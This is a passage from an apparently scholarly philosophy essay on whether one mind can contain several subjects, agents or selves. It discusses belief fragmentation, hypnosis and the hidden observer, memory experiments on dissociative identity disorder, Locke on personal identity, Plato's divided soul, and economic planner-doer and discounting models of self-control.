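A person can also hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described his own mistaken beliefs about Princeton, where he worked. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the local railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief allowed for an error of up to 20 degrees, but the first two still implied that the street and the railroad were at least 50 degrees apart, which is too far to be roughly parallel.

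Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, and another contained the belief about the railroad's. Both contained the belief that the two were parallel. On his account, something is true according to a person's beliefs if and only if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of his three beliefs meets this condition, but their conjunction does not, because no fragment contains all three. For the same reason, a valid inference from two of his beliefs might lead to something he did not believe, if the premises came from different fragments.

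When the fragments came together, Lewis changed his mind and decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. We can explain this by saying that he had failed to put together several things he believed, without supposing that two believers had been disagreeing about Princeton.

Elga and Rayo develop this idea with access tables, which list the information available to someone in different situations. They imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. We could say that she believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he did not, but that would also be true of a witness with the opposite pattern. An access table distinguishes the two by listing the information available to each witness in each task.

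| Task | What the original witness indicates | What the other witness indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Picking someone out of a line-up | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping to draw the criminal | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a theory of rational choice. Standard decision theory represents a person's beliefs with a single credence function, which assigns a probability to each possibility. She should choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Elga and Rayo instead give one person a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice she might face. For each choice, she should maximize expected utility using the corresponding credence function. They treat the whole family as a single state of mind.

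This theory risks explaining too little, because a theorist who gave every situation its own credence function would only list what the person does, without explaining why. Elga and Rayo reply that the situations should be specific enough to capture her behaviour but general enough to reveal a pattern. In a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds these theories promising but "still a crude simplification". His example is a chess player who fails to see that his move allows an easy checkmate. Some failures may occur because something is hard to work out, even when all the information is in one place. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes these two explanations of how one person can fail to use what she knows.

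An access table does not establish that there is only one subject. Elga and Rayo also apply their approach to a split-brain patient who says he saw a shovel but hands over a toy chicken. We could make a similar table for two people in a hotel, listing what the night porter can tell guests and what the manager can tell them. The tables do not describe the mechanisms that make information available, so we need other evidence to tell whether there is one thinker or two. Fragmentation theories do show that information can be unavailable to a subject for some purposes and still belong to that subject.

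### The hidden observer

In a more difficult case, someone seems to report the information that the person denies having. In the 1970s the psychologist Ernest Hilgard and his colleagues at Stanford hypnotized people, suggested that they would feel no pain, and put one of their arms in ice-cold water. Bitter reports that most of them looked relaxed and said they felt little or no pain. The experimenter then addressed a "hidden observer", a part of the person that was supposedly aware of everything, for example by saying that this part would answer when he put his hand on the person's shoulder. The same person would then report pain.

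Accounts differ on how much pain these covert reports described. According to Bitter, they matched the reports of people who were awake and not hypnotized. Another account says that people reported less pain than they would have felt when awake, and did not seem to suffer while reporting it. The difference matters because someone might notice that cold water is hurting an arm without finding the pain distressing.

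Hilgard's finding had precedents. Bitter retells a case from James, in which a man's hand was numb while it wrote automatically. When James pricked the hand hard, the man gave no sign of noticing, but he complained in writing that James was hurting the hand. James concluded that in some people consciousness can split into parts that coexist but ignore each other.

Hilgard's conclusion is less clear. According to the dissertation *Hilgard's Hidden Observer*, an essay he published in 1973 seems to describe the hidden observer as an additional centre of consciousness. *Hypnosis and the unity of consciousness* counts him among the theorists who think hypnosis shows that the unity of consciousness is an illusion.

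The case is stronger than tacit grammar because the reports are in words and concern pain, which is normally an experience. However, a person could have information about a harmful stimulus without feeling pain. Bitter considers three explanations:

- On the zombie model, nobody feels the pain, and unconscious information produces the covert report. We would then have to give up the idea that pain is always felt, or that voluntary behaviour always involves experience.
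- On the switching model, the person feels pain at some moments and not at others. Her experience would then be less continuous than it seems.
- On the dissociation model, someone feels the pain while the person who denies it has other experiences. Consciousness would then be disunified.

Bitter thinks that each model conflicts with something we ordinarily believe and that choosing between them is hard. Only the dissociation model includes a separate stream of consciousness, and Bayne rejects the idea of such a stream. According to Closer to Truth's *Bayne's Unified Multidimensional Consciousness*, he accepts that access unity breaks down in hypnosis but denies that phenomenal unity does.

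When people speak as the hidden observer, they also seem to know both what the hypnotized part has experienced and what it denies. This would be surprising if there were two separate subjects with no access to each other's experiences, but less so if one person has all the information and follows a suggestion to leave some of it out of her ordinary reports.

The psychologist Nicholas Spanos thought that the experimenter's instructions produced the hidden observer. In 1980 he and Erin Hewitt told some highly hypnotizable people that their hidden part would be more aware of the pain than they were, and told others that it would be less aware. When speaking for the hidden part, the first group reported more pain and the second group reported less.

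Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005), in *The hidden observer*, criticize a later experiment by Green and colleagues that also varied the instructions. They complain, among other things, that the experimenters did not screen participants well enough. The experiment compared hypnotized people with simulators, who only pretended to be hypnotized, which can help show whether people are just doing what they think the experimenter wants. Kihlstrom and Barnier point out that the two groups responded very differently when told that the hidden part would be less aware. They also argue that hypnosis by its nature allows wording to influence what people do and experience, so a change in the reports does not show that the hidden observer is an artefact of the method.

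This defence is partly reasonable. If hypnosis can really change pain, it should be no surprise that a suggestion can change it further. But if instructions can make covert reports of pain go up or down, we cannot treat those reports as independent evidence of pain that was there before the experimenter gave the instructions. It would help to keep the instructions the same and vary the temperature of the water without telling anyone. If the covert reports followed the temperature while the ordinary reports did not, the person would have registered information that she denied having. We still would not know whether anyone had felt the pain, because unconscious processing might be enough to produce an accurate report.

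### What else a second subject would need

If the covert reports were reliable, an investigator might still want to show that they came from a second subject. The evidence could be experiences separate from the person's own, general use of the information in reasoning and planning, or a first-person point of view.

A subject is whatever has experiences, so a second subject would need experiences of its own. A pain that the hypnotized person feels but cannot report is still her pain. The case for a second subject is stronger if the pain is not phenomenally unified with the rest of her experience, but someone who counts subjects by organisms would still say that one subject has both.

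General reasoning is easier to test, and Stich's account of belief suggests how. An experimenter could tell the hidden observer that the person should take a taxi home instead of the bus if her pain is above five on a ten-point scale. The hidden observer might then work out that she would need cash and should ring her sister to say she would be early. If so, the information about pain would be combining with other beliefs in a way that a rule of grammar does not.

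But a subject need not be capable of such reasoning. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain without being able to plan a journey, and a second subject might be equally limited. Good planning would not prove that there was a second subject either. Dienes and Perner use Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory to argue that even executive control, which includes planning and overcoming strong habits, could be unconscious, and that hypnosis is an example. If they are right, a hypnotized person could carry out her own plan without being conscious of her intention. General reasoning therefore bears more directly on whether there is a second agent or mind than on whether there is a second subject.

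A first-person point of view may mean only that there is someone for whom an experience is like something. Every subject has a point of view in that sense, so requiring one adds nothing to requiring experience. The term may instead mean being able to think about oneself as oneself. A subject does not need this ability, since babies and many animals presumably have experiences without it. Bitter also mentions people who lose self-consciousness while absorbed in an activity but remain conscious. The ability matters more for whether there is a second person who could make promises or resent being ignored.

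Even when available, a first-person report may be poor evidence. If an experimenter asks a person to speak as a hidden part, that person will naturally say "I", as an actor does on stage. It would be stronger evidence if the hidden observer asked, unprompted, what would happen to it when the session ended.

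## Separate memories and identities: dissociative identity disorder

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke imagined two consciousnesses taking turns in one body, one by day and the other by night, with no memory passing between them. He asked whether the day-man and the night-man would not be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

Locke expected his readers to agree because of how he defined a person. He used "man" for the living human being, and could accept that the example contained only one man. A person, for Locke, was a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and that extends only as far back as this consciousness does. If the night-man breaks a window, the day-man cannot remember it as something he did. On Locke's account, a different person broke the window, and it would be unjust to punish the day-man for it.

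But amnesia alone does not seem to create a new person. A woman who has forgotten her week in hospital after a car crash was still the patient in the bed. Locke replied to this kind of objection that she is the same human being as the patient but not the same person, which few people would accept. Thomas Reid later pointed out that Locke's account can also contradict itself. He imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he received as a boy, although the young officer remembered it. By Locke's standard, the general is the same person as the officer, who is the same person as the boy, but the general and the boy are different people.

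The usual repair requires only a chain of overlapping memories, so the officer's memories connect the general to the boy. If the day-man and the night-man share no memories, no such chain joins them, and there are still two persons on the repaired account. But if both remember the same childhood, a chain leads from each of them back to one boy, and it is no longer clear that there are two. The example also leaves the number of subjects open, because the two men never have experiences at the same moment. Someone who counts subjects by counting organisms can say that one subject has lost access to half of his life.

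### Alters and where they come from

Dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, is the clinical condition closest to Locke's example. A person with the disorder presents alters and has gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) gives an estimate that 1.5 percent of American adults have it in any one year.

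The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two forms of dissociative identity disorder. In one, the alters take turns, and each recalls only the periods when she was active. In the other, called co-conscious, two alters are supposedly present together, and the one who is speaking says that someone else in her head has thoughts and gives her commands. Only the first form resembles Locke's example.

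Clinicians disagree about what causes the disorder. On the trauma model, a child who cannot escape severe abuse learns to cope by dissociating. In one version of this model, the personality then divides into parts, some of which carry the traumatic memories while others manage work and family without those memories. On the sociocognitive model, films, books, cultural expectations and suggestive therapists lead people to believe that they consist of several parts. Proponents of this model accept that the patients are suffering, but think a therapist may have taught them to interpret changing moods as separate identities.

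The two models have moved closer together. Bachrach and Huntjens note that both now allow for several contributing factors, and that newer versions of the sociocognitive model accept that many patients may have experienced trauma, but not that the trauma directly caused the disorder. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place* gives trauma more weight and treats its link to severe dissociation as established.

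Suggestion could plausibly explain some cases. In *Speaking for our selves*, Humphrey and Dennett (1989) describe a partly reconstructed but typical case in which a doctor hypnotizes a patient and asks for the part of her "that hasn't yet come forward". A flirtatious alter introduces herself at once. They also report that the number of known cases rose from 200 in 1980 to about 4,000 by the end of the decade. This growth might mean that therapists were creating the disorder, or that they had learned to recognize it.

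The cause of the disorder does not settle how many subjects there are. Abuse could leave one subject badly fragmented, and suggestion could conceivably produce a second one. But if a therapist's expectations can produce an alter's account of herself, that account is weaker evidence that she existed as a subject before the therapy.

### Testing the barrier between memories

When an alter says that she remembers nothing, she may be unable to remember, or she may have a memory that she does not recognize as her own. Early case studies could not distinguish these possibilities. One described a 31-year-old woman whose main identity reported no abuse, while a nine-year-old identity described abuse but reported no memory of recent years. Either identity might have been able to retrieve memories that she did not report.

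Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, looked for effects of information that an alter denied knowing. They recruited eleven women with the disorder and analysed the results of nine. Each woman chose one identity who reported a traumatic past and another who reported no memory of it. The experiment took three sessions, each a week apart:

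1. The identity with traumatic memories answered questions about herself, such as the name of her best friend and her favourite food. The amnesic identity then answered the questions for herself and tried to answer them for the other identity.
2. The amnesic identity rated how personally relevant various words were to her.
3. The amnesic identity memorized three new words. As words appeared on a screen, she had to press "yes" for those three and "no" for any other, within 0.8 seconds.

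The words that called for "no" included her own answers from the first session, the other identity's answers and some irrelevant words. People tend to hesitate before pressing "no" when a word has personal significance. The patients took an average of 487 milliseconds to reject the other identity's answers and 462 to reject irrelevant words. For 27 women without the disorder, the words in the "other identity" category were also irrelevant, and the averages were 452 and 449. The patients therefore seemed to recognize details they had said they did not know.

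The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers included the patients' own answers to check that the test worked, but the patients were not significantly slower to reject these than to reject irrelevant words, perhaps because only nine patients took part. The researchers also tested 23 amateur actors who pretended to have the disorder and tried to hide that they recognized the other identity's answers. The actors slowed down too, so we cannot tell from a slower response whether someone is pretending.

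The delay might also come from memory without awareness, like the memory behind H.M.'s mirror drawing. Huntjens and colleagues reply that the other identity's answers should then have seemed slightly familiar, but that the patients did not rate them as significantly more relevant than the irrelevant words. This reply is weak because unconscious memory need not feel familiar. The patients also rated the other identity's answers somewhat higher on average, 3.7 against 2.6 on a nine-point scale, and with so few patients, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

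An earlier experiment by Huntjens's group gives more direct evidence. One identity learned a list of words, and after a switch, a second identity who reported amnesia learned another list. In the second identity, patients recalled words from the first list, and they recognized words from it two hours later. Kong and colleagues replicated and extended the results in a different group of patients.

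### Stories and activities

In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (2021), Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues tested memory for events. In their first study, one identity listened to a story and imagined herself in it, for example feeding ducks in a park. After a switch, another identity heard a different story. The patient then switched back, and the first identity tried to recognize sentences from both stories. The second study used activities instead of stories, such as colouring in shapes and filling cups with water. The table gives the average percentage of details that people recognized.

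| Group | First story | Second story | First activities | Second activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (12, then 14) | 67 | 35 | 79 | 38 |
| Actors simulating the disorder (14, then 16) | 83 | 1 | 92 | 3 |
| People given only the first set (21) | 86 | 2 | 89 | 10 |
| People given both sets (20) | 84 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

The patients recognized far more of the other identity's experiences than people who had never had those experiences, but far fewer than people who had been given both sets of activities without any switch. They accepted very few false sentences, so they were not simply guessing "yes". Their scores for the second set varied widely, so some may have had a much more complete memory than others.

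The actors said they remembered almost nothing, as people might if they thought a convincing patient should remember nothing. The patients' different responses are some evidence that they were not deliberately pretending, but someone else might pretend more subtly than the actors did. Marsh and colleagues conclude that they cannot determine whether the patients were unable to retrieve some of the material, were simulating amnesia or reported amnesia for another reason.

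*Apparent Amnesia* favours an explanation based on what patients believe about their memories. A woman convinced that a memory belongs to another identity may not search for it, much as someone who is sure she left her keys at work does not look in her coat. The paper suggests that she may also retrieve the memory intact but not use it, because it does not seem to be hers. She could then sincerely report amnesia even though her memory was working.

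Bachrach and Huntjens conclude from about twenty years of such experiments that the personality is not divided into sealed compartments. They treat alters as extreme versions of the changing emotional states everyone has. Huntjens worked on many of the experiments they reviewed, so this is not an independent assessment. The participants were also stable enough to switch identities on request, and remembering a word about abuse is very different from remembering the abuse. *Big chunks of blank memory* describes amnesia in trauma survivors as still poorly understood.

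The experiments show that the patients who took part were unlike Locke's day-man and night-man, at least for the material tested. This removes one reason for counting two subjects, but it does not prove there is only one, since two subjects could share a store of memories.

### Miss Beauchamp and the concept of a person

Kathleen Wilkes distrusted imaginary cases such as Locke's because they leave out too much of the background. In *Real People* (1988) she turned to a patient whose physician, Morton Prince of Boston, called her Christine Beauchamp. Prince described three personalities in this patient, a conscientious and sickly student, a more irritable and assertive woman, and the mischievous Sally, who played tricks on the student. Sally claimed that she stayed conscious while the student was in control and knew what the student was thinking. The student knew about Sally only indirectly.

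Wilkes thought that our ordinary standards for being a person conflict here. Prince could reason with each of these characters and hold her to what she said, which suggests several persons. But they shared one body and one history, and none of them had a complete life of her own. Wilkes doubted that the concept of a person determines how many persons there are in such a case.

Her doubt does not straightforwardly apply to subjects. Suppose Sally was amused while the student was writing a letter. We might be unable to decide whether Sally was a person, but it still seems that somebody either felt amusement at that moment or did not. Prince's evidence that somebody did was mostly Sally's later testimony.

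### Centres of self-awareness and spokesmen

In *First Person Plural* (1991), Stephen Braude holds that alters are distinct centres of self-awareness. Each regards certain thoughts and feelings as her own and disowns others, both in what she believes about them and in how they feel to her. According to the Encyclopedia, he also thinks that the disorder involves phenomenal disunity. But he argues that a single subject underlies the alters, partly because they share a language and many abilities and have complementary roles.

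A person can disown an experience and still have it. An alter may say that the anger belongs to someone else while her heart is pounding and her thoughts keep returning to the quarrel. If so, she feels the anger but is wrong about whose it is. Braude's centres may therefore correspond to different ways of claiming experiences, without each having a separate stream of consciousness.

Humphrey and Dennett also accept that there may be several selves, but by a self they mean something less than a subject. They compare a human being to the United States, where no single agency in Washington has all the memories and opinions that people attribute to the country, but a president speaks for it. They suggest that the brain likewise has many subsystems, and that one version of "the real me" usually comes to speak for them all. A child has no spokesman at first. She and the people around her try out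 different descriptions of who she is, and normally one description wins. If an abused child cannot fit her experiences into one story, several descriptions may compete, and each may take control of her speech for a while.

On this account, self-description helps create the self it describes. An alter who describes herself as fearless may take risks that the patient otherwise would not, and this behaviour then supports the description. The alter can affect what the patient does without being another inner observer. Someone who accepts the account could therefore count three selves in a patient but only one stream of consciousness.

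Humphrey and Dennett set demanding standards for real multiplicity and say that nobody has shown that any case meets them all. For example, people outside the therapy should find each self convincing, and the splitting should generally have occurred before treatment. They found little evidence from family or colleagues that was independent of the diagnosis. They were more impressed by patients' bewilderment. For example, one young man who was trying to grow a beard did not know who kept shaving it off.

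They also wrote that memory tests had indicated genuine amnesia between identities for new information. The later experiments by Huntjens and Marsh make this conclusion much less certain.

### One person with a disorder

Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews argued in 2003 that a patient with dissociative identity disorder is a single person with a severe mental disorder. They compare the patient's symptoms with those of delusional disorders. When a man with schizophrenia says that someone else's thoughts are in his head, his doctors do not conclude that his head contains another thinker. Kennett and Matthews think that anyone who treats an alter's similar reports differently has the burden of proof.

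Kennett and Matthews count a patient with dissociative identity disorder as one person, but in their work on responsibility they argue that the disorder can damage her control over her conduct so badly that she should not be blamed for what she does. They can therefore excuse her without claiming, as a defender of several persons might, that one alter is blameless because another did it.

The comparison with delusions is persuasive as long as the main evidence for another person is what the patient says about herself. Independent evidence of two simultaneous streams of consciousness would make it less persuasive. Kennett and Matthews could still say that one person had both streams, but they could no longer dismiss the second as part of a false belief.

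### From several alters to several streams

One argument for several streams starts from the alters themselves. The Encyclopedia sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Different alters are different subjects, agents or centres of consciousness.
2. Different subjects, agents or centres have different streams of consciousness.
3. Therefore, a patient with several alters has several streams.

Kennett and Matthews would reject the first premise, and the Encyclopedia also questions the second. Suppose a patient is looking at a blue wall and listening to the rain when she switches from an adult identity to a child identity. She will usually still see the wall and hear the rain, so it may be more reasonable to say that one continuous stream of consciousness passes from the first subject to the second than that one stream ends and another begins.

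This reply removes the reason to infer several streams, but it also makes it harder for anyone who counts subjects by their streams to say that there is more than one subject. On Dainton's view, if the experience of the rain continues through the switch, that is a strong reason to say that one subject was there throughout. To say that a single stream passes between two subjects, we need another way to tell them apart, such as by their memories or their views of themselves.

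A second argument is that separate streams are needed to explain the symptoms, because if the adult and the child had one continuous stream, the adult would remember what happened while the child was in control. But people forget much of what happens within a single stream, and a patient might fail to recall an afternoon because she avoids thinking about it or does not regard it as part of her life.

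The co-conscious form seems to offer better evidence because it involves two alters at the same time. But a patient who hears an alter giving her orders has the experience of hearing them. The Encyclopedia compares her with someone who hallucinates a stranger's voice, and nobody infers from a hallucination that the stranger is speaking in a second stream of consciousness.

Sally's claim to know the student's thoughts is also hard to interpret. She may have had her own thoughts about what the student was thinking, as a close friend might. Alternatively, the student's thought may itself have been one of Sally's experiences. If Sally had it together with her own amusement, the two states were phenomenally unified, even though the student did not feel the amusement. This would be partial unity, with two subjects sharing one thought, rather than two separate streams.

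The Encyclopedia mentions another explanation, that the disorder divides self-consciousness but leaves phenomenal unity intact. Self-consciousness is unified when someone is aware of herself as the one subject of her various experiences. A patient might feel fear, see her bedroom and hear a voice, all within one stream, but think of the fear as belonging to a child named Anna. This explains why she talks about other people inside her, without requiring any experiences outside that stream.

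### What each sign adds

Amnesia by itself is very weak evidence for a second subject. A single subject could lose its memory completely and permanently, and the experiments suggest that many patients can access more of their memories than they report. Separate memories matter more when each set grows over time and guides a separate life, as with Locke's pair. They may then support counting two persons, at least on Locke's account of what a person is.

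Different goals are evidence of a divided agent. One of Humphrey and Dennett's patients told the police that an impostor was taking money from her bank account. If an alter was withdrawing it for plans that the patient would have opposed, there is some reason to count two of Rovane's rational points of view. But a man who hides his gambling from his wife, and tries not to think about it himself, also pursues goals that conflict with his other plans, and this conflict does not show that someone else experiences placing the bets.

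An alter's self-description is most directly evidence of how the alter thinks of itself. Humphrey and Dennett met a woman whose male alter, Bruce, said he had turned out to be "a male living in a woman's body". If she is sincere, this statement is good evidence that her self-consciousness is not unified. But people can be sincerely wrong about who they are. A man who believes he is Napoleon does not create another subject by believing it, so Bruce's statement is weak evidence that the woman's body contains another subject.

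The case for more than one subject would be strongest if two alters were conscious at the same time, because alters who alternate could share a single stream of consciousness. An alter's later claim that she was watching all along is not enough, since she may be inventing a memory or drawing on information that nobody experienced at the time. The evidence would be better if the patient's hand wrote sensible answers during a conversation about something else, as Janet reported of Lucie, and the speaking alter could not report the written exchange. An investigator would still have to rule out unconscious processing, rapid switching and influence from the experimenter. If someone experienced the written exchange separately from the spoken one, the patient's body would contain two streams, but an animalist could still say that both belonged to one subject, the patient.

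## Conflicting goals and models of several selves in one agent

Alters with different goals are an extreme case of the ordinary conflict between one person's goals. For example, a man sets his alarm for six so he can run before work, but when it rings he turns it off and goes back to sleep. We might say that part of him wanted to run and part of him wanted to sleep. Philosophers and economists have built theories on this way of talking, some of which treat the parts almost as separate agents.

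### Plato's thirsty man

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that the soul has parts:

1. The same thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling a thing closer and pushing it away.
3. Thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink or healthy drink.
4. Some people are thirsty and at the same time refuse to drink.
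5. Therefore, what draws them towards drinking is different from what holds them back.

The third premise matters because if thirst were a desire for good drink, someone who thought the water was bad for him would not thirst for it, and there would be no opposition to explain. Plato thinks thirst is a desire for drink of any kind, so a thirsty man's refusal to drink must have another source. Socrates calls this source reason, because such refusals come from calculation, and calls the source of thirst appetite. He adds a third part, spirit, because people can be angry with their own desires. His example is Leontius, who passed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them but was also disgusted. He covered his head, then gave in, ran up to them and told his eyes to take their fill.

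Socrates illustrates the first premise with an archer, who pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it with the other. The hands are parts of the archer, but neither is an archer. Socrates also mentions a spinning top, which is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference, so the opposites don't require two separable pieces. The thirsty man might likewise want water because his mouth is dry and refuse it because he has to fast before an operation. His two different reasons may be enough to avoid the contradiction without dividing him into two parts.

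The argument may also produce too many parts. If a man wants another beer and also wants to catch the last bus, appetite may need one part for beer and another for going home. Plato's defender can reply that these desires conflict only because of the bus timetable, whereas the thirsty man's reason opposes drinking itself. This reply limits the number of parts, but it makes the argument depend on a theory about kinds of motive as well as on the impossibility of doing opposite things at once.

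Plato's argument does not establish that the parts of the soul are agents, though he often describes them that way. In his descriptions, reason ought to rule, appetite rebels, and spirit takes sides, like the classes in a city. Reason resembles an agent in that it calculates, but thirst, on his account, does not even distinguish hot drink from cold. The argument also gives no reason to count two subjects, because none of its premises is about who has which experiences, and the fourth describes one man who is thirsty and refuses to drink.

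### Davidson's partitioned mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson divided the mind for a different reason: to explain how someone can reach a conclusion and act against it. He thought conflict alone needs no special explanation, because people routinely weigh reasons on both sides of a decision. In his example, a man walking in a park picks up a branch from the path, so that nobody will trip over it, and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he realizes that the branch may stick out of the hedge and endanger people. He judges that, all things considered, it is not worth going back, but he goes back anyway.

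The man's desire to move the branch is a reason for going back, but he doesn't think it is a good enough one. He also accepts the principle that he should do what he judges best. According to Davidson, the desire causes him to ignore this principle but is not a reason against it, so one of his mental states has caused something for which it is not a reason.

One person's mental state often causes a mental state in another person without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish to have you there causes you to want a closer look, but it is not your reason for wanting one. Davidson proposed that a single mind can contain partly independent structures that affect one another in the same way. Each structure is a network of beliefs and desires that support one another, and is more consistent than the mind as a whole. The boundary between two structures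 lies where a state in one affects a state in the other without being a reason for it.

Davidson did not think of these structures as people. They can overlap, so that one belief belongs to both, and he denied that each must contain a little agent. They resemble the fragments into which Lewis divided his beliefs about Princeton. We also can't count minds by looking for mental causes that are not reasons for what they cause. Davidson gives the example of remembering a name by humming a tune. The humming causes the memory without being a reason for it, but this is not irrational, and we wouldn't say that it involves two minds.

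*Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against John Heil, who thinks that weakness of will can be explained without dividing the mind. Suppose a teacher judges that he has little reason to insult a student, but his desire to do so is far stronger than its low ranking in his judgement would suggest. He may then act on the desire although he knows better. Davidson's defender could object that this treats the desire as a blind force and so leaves out what is irrational about the action. But a desire can have both a content and a strength. Heil's explanation seems at least as good as Davidson's, since Davidson admitted that partitioning the mind doesn't explain why the division developed.

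### Pears's rational subsystem

David Pears took the parts more literally in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). Suppose a man wants to believe that his cough is harmless, although he has read enough to know better. On Pears's account, his wish for the belief can become the nucleus of a subsystem with its own aim. The rest of the man, the main system, would reject the belief if it considered the evidence, so the subsystem keeps the evidence from coming to mind. This is a rational way for the subsystem to pursue its aim, and the irrationality belongs only to the man as a whole.

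This comes close to counting two agents, because the subsystem has an aim, information about what the main system will do, and a way of interfering. In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988), Mark Johnston asked why such a subagent would deceive the man. Perhaps it enjoys doing so or wants to spare him anxiety, but we have no independent evidence of either motive. We would also have to explain how it learned to deceive him.

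Johnston proposed instead that anxiety and the wish to be well cause the comforting belief directly. The belief persists because it relieves the anxiety, and no part of the man intends to produce it. Johnston called such a process a mental tropism, after the way plants grow towards light. This is a better explanation of simple wishful thinking, but it is less clearly adequate when someone works hard to avoid the evidence, for example by changing doctors whenever one of them orders a scan. Even then, the man himself could be changing doctors because he is afraid of the result.

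### Planners and doers

Economists arrived at similar models through a puzzle about choice. In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler recalls serving cashews to fellow graduate students before dinner. When they had eaten half the bowl, he hid the rest in the pantry, and everyone thanked him. Their thanks are puzzling under standard economic theory, which holds that an extra option cannot make a consumer worse off because she can always turn it down.

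*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a person as an organization with one planner and a separate doer for each period of her life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about how much it enjoys that period. The planner cares about the enjoyment of all the doers. Since the doers all draw on the same lifetime income, an unrestrained first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it, leaving nothing for the others.

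The planner can respond by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making the doer feel guilty about spending. Guilt reduces spending, but it also makes what the doer buys less enjoyable. The planner therefore increases the guilt only until any more would hurt the present doer as much as it would help the later ones. A rule avoids this loss of enjoyment but may be inflexible or may need someone else to enforce it.

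If a woman makes one spending decision a year for forty years, the model has forty-one components, but it doesn't follow that there are forty-one agents in her. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) says that in the published model a single individual is both planner and doer.

The evidence for the model is that people control themselves with the same methods that firms use to control employees. A bank may forbid its loan officer to lend to friends, and a gambler may leave most of his money at home. This supports the model's account of self-control but is poor evidence that a person contains two agents, because a single agent who foresees temptation would use the same methods. Odysseus, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would want when he heard the Sirens.

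Shefrin and Thaler also point out that a change in preferences alone does not make such devices rational. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon but always prefers meat by dinner time has no reason to buy fish at three unless his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. People who bind themselves usually think that their long-term preference is the right one. This suggests that the "planner" is the person's own considered judgement, not someone else trying to manage them.

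### Schelling's successive selves

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) describes selves that take turns. He discusses smokers who carry no cigarettes and have to beg them from other people. Such a smoker behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who loves tobacco. The first may be in control most of the time, but the second needs only an occasional turn to ruin the plan. They cannot compromise because they are never present together. The law also seldom lets one bind the other. For example, a man cannot have himself locked up in a diet clinic against his later wishes.

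Saying that someone behaves like two people is only a comparison, but Schelling went further. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he suggested that anything as complicated as a brain should be "capable of representing more than one 'person'", citing amnesia, hypnosis and anaesthesia as evidence. He may be right about brains, but the smoker is a weak example of two persons in one brain. When she lights up, she remembers deciding to stop, and the next morning she remembers the cigarette and regrets it. Her two selves share their memories, unlike Locke's day-man and night-man. As with alters who take turns, one stream of consciousness could continue from one self to the other.

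### Ainslie's bargaining

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained such reversals by how people value delayed rewards. In a common version of his theory, the present value V of a reward is A/(1+kD), where A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a woman can have either 50 units of something or 100 units three days later. The table shows the present value of each reward as the smaller one approaches.

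| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 units | Value of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| 2 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 1 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Five days ahead, she prefers to wait for the larger reward. Two days ahead, she values the two rewards equally, and after that she prefers the smaller one. Only the delays change, while the formula and the amounts stay the same. Her later choice therefore conflicts with her plan even though she values everything by a single rule and has no second evaluator who wants the smaller reward.

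The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If each day of delay instead reduced a reward's value by a fixed percentage, the ratio between the two values would stay the same as both rewards approached, and her preference would never reverse. Shefrin and Thaler explain that the economist Robert Strotz had already shown this in the 1950s.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* describes someone who plans each morning to have a productive evening and then drinks in the afternoon. He needs a way to get through the hours when he prefers drinking. Ainslie proposes that a person can bargain with his future interests by treating today's choice as a precedent. If he drinks today, he will expect to drink tomorrow too, so more than today's work depends on the choice.

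The woman in the table can do the same. One day before the smaller reward, she values it at 25 and the larger one at 20. But suppose she faces the same choice again four and eight days later, and expects to choose each time as she does now. The three smaller rewards are then worth 25 + 8.3 + 5 = 38.3 to her and the three larger ones 20 + 11.1 + 7.7 = 38.8, so she narrowly prefers to wait.

In Ainslie's model, the bargaining between "interests" takes place in one person's reasoning about her own later behaviour. The woman's future interest cannot make an offer, so she has to predict what she will want. This is the least literal of the models, and it accounts for much of what made the others attractive. It does not prove that there is only one evaluator in her brain, because two systems that discount at different rates could together produce a similar discount curve.

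### Brain imaging of immediate and delayed rewards

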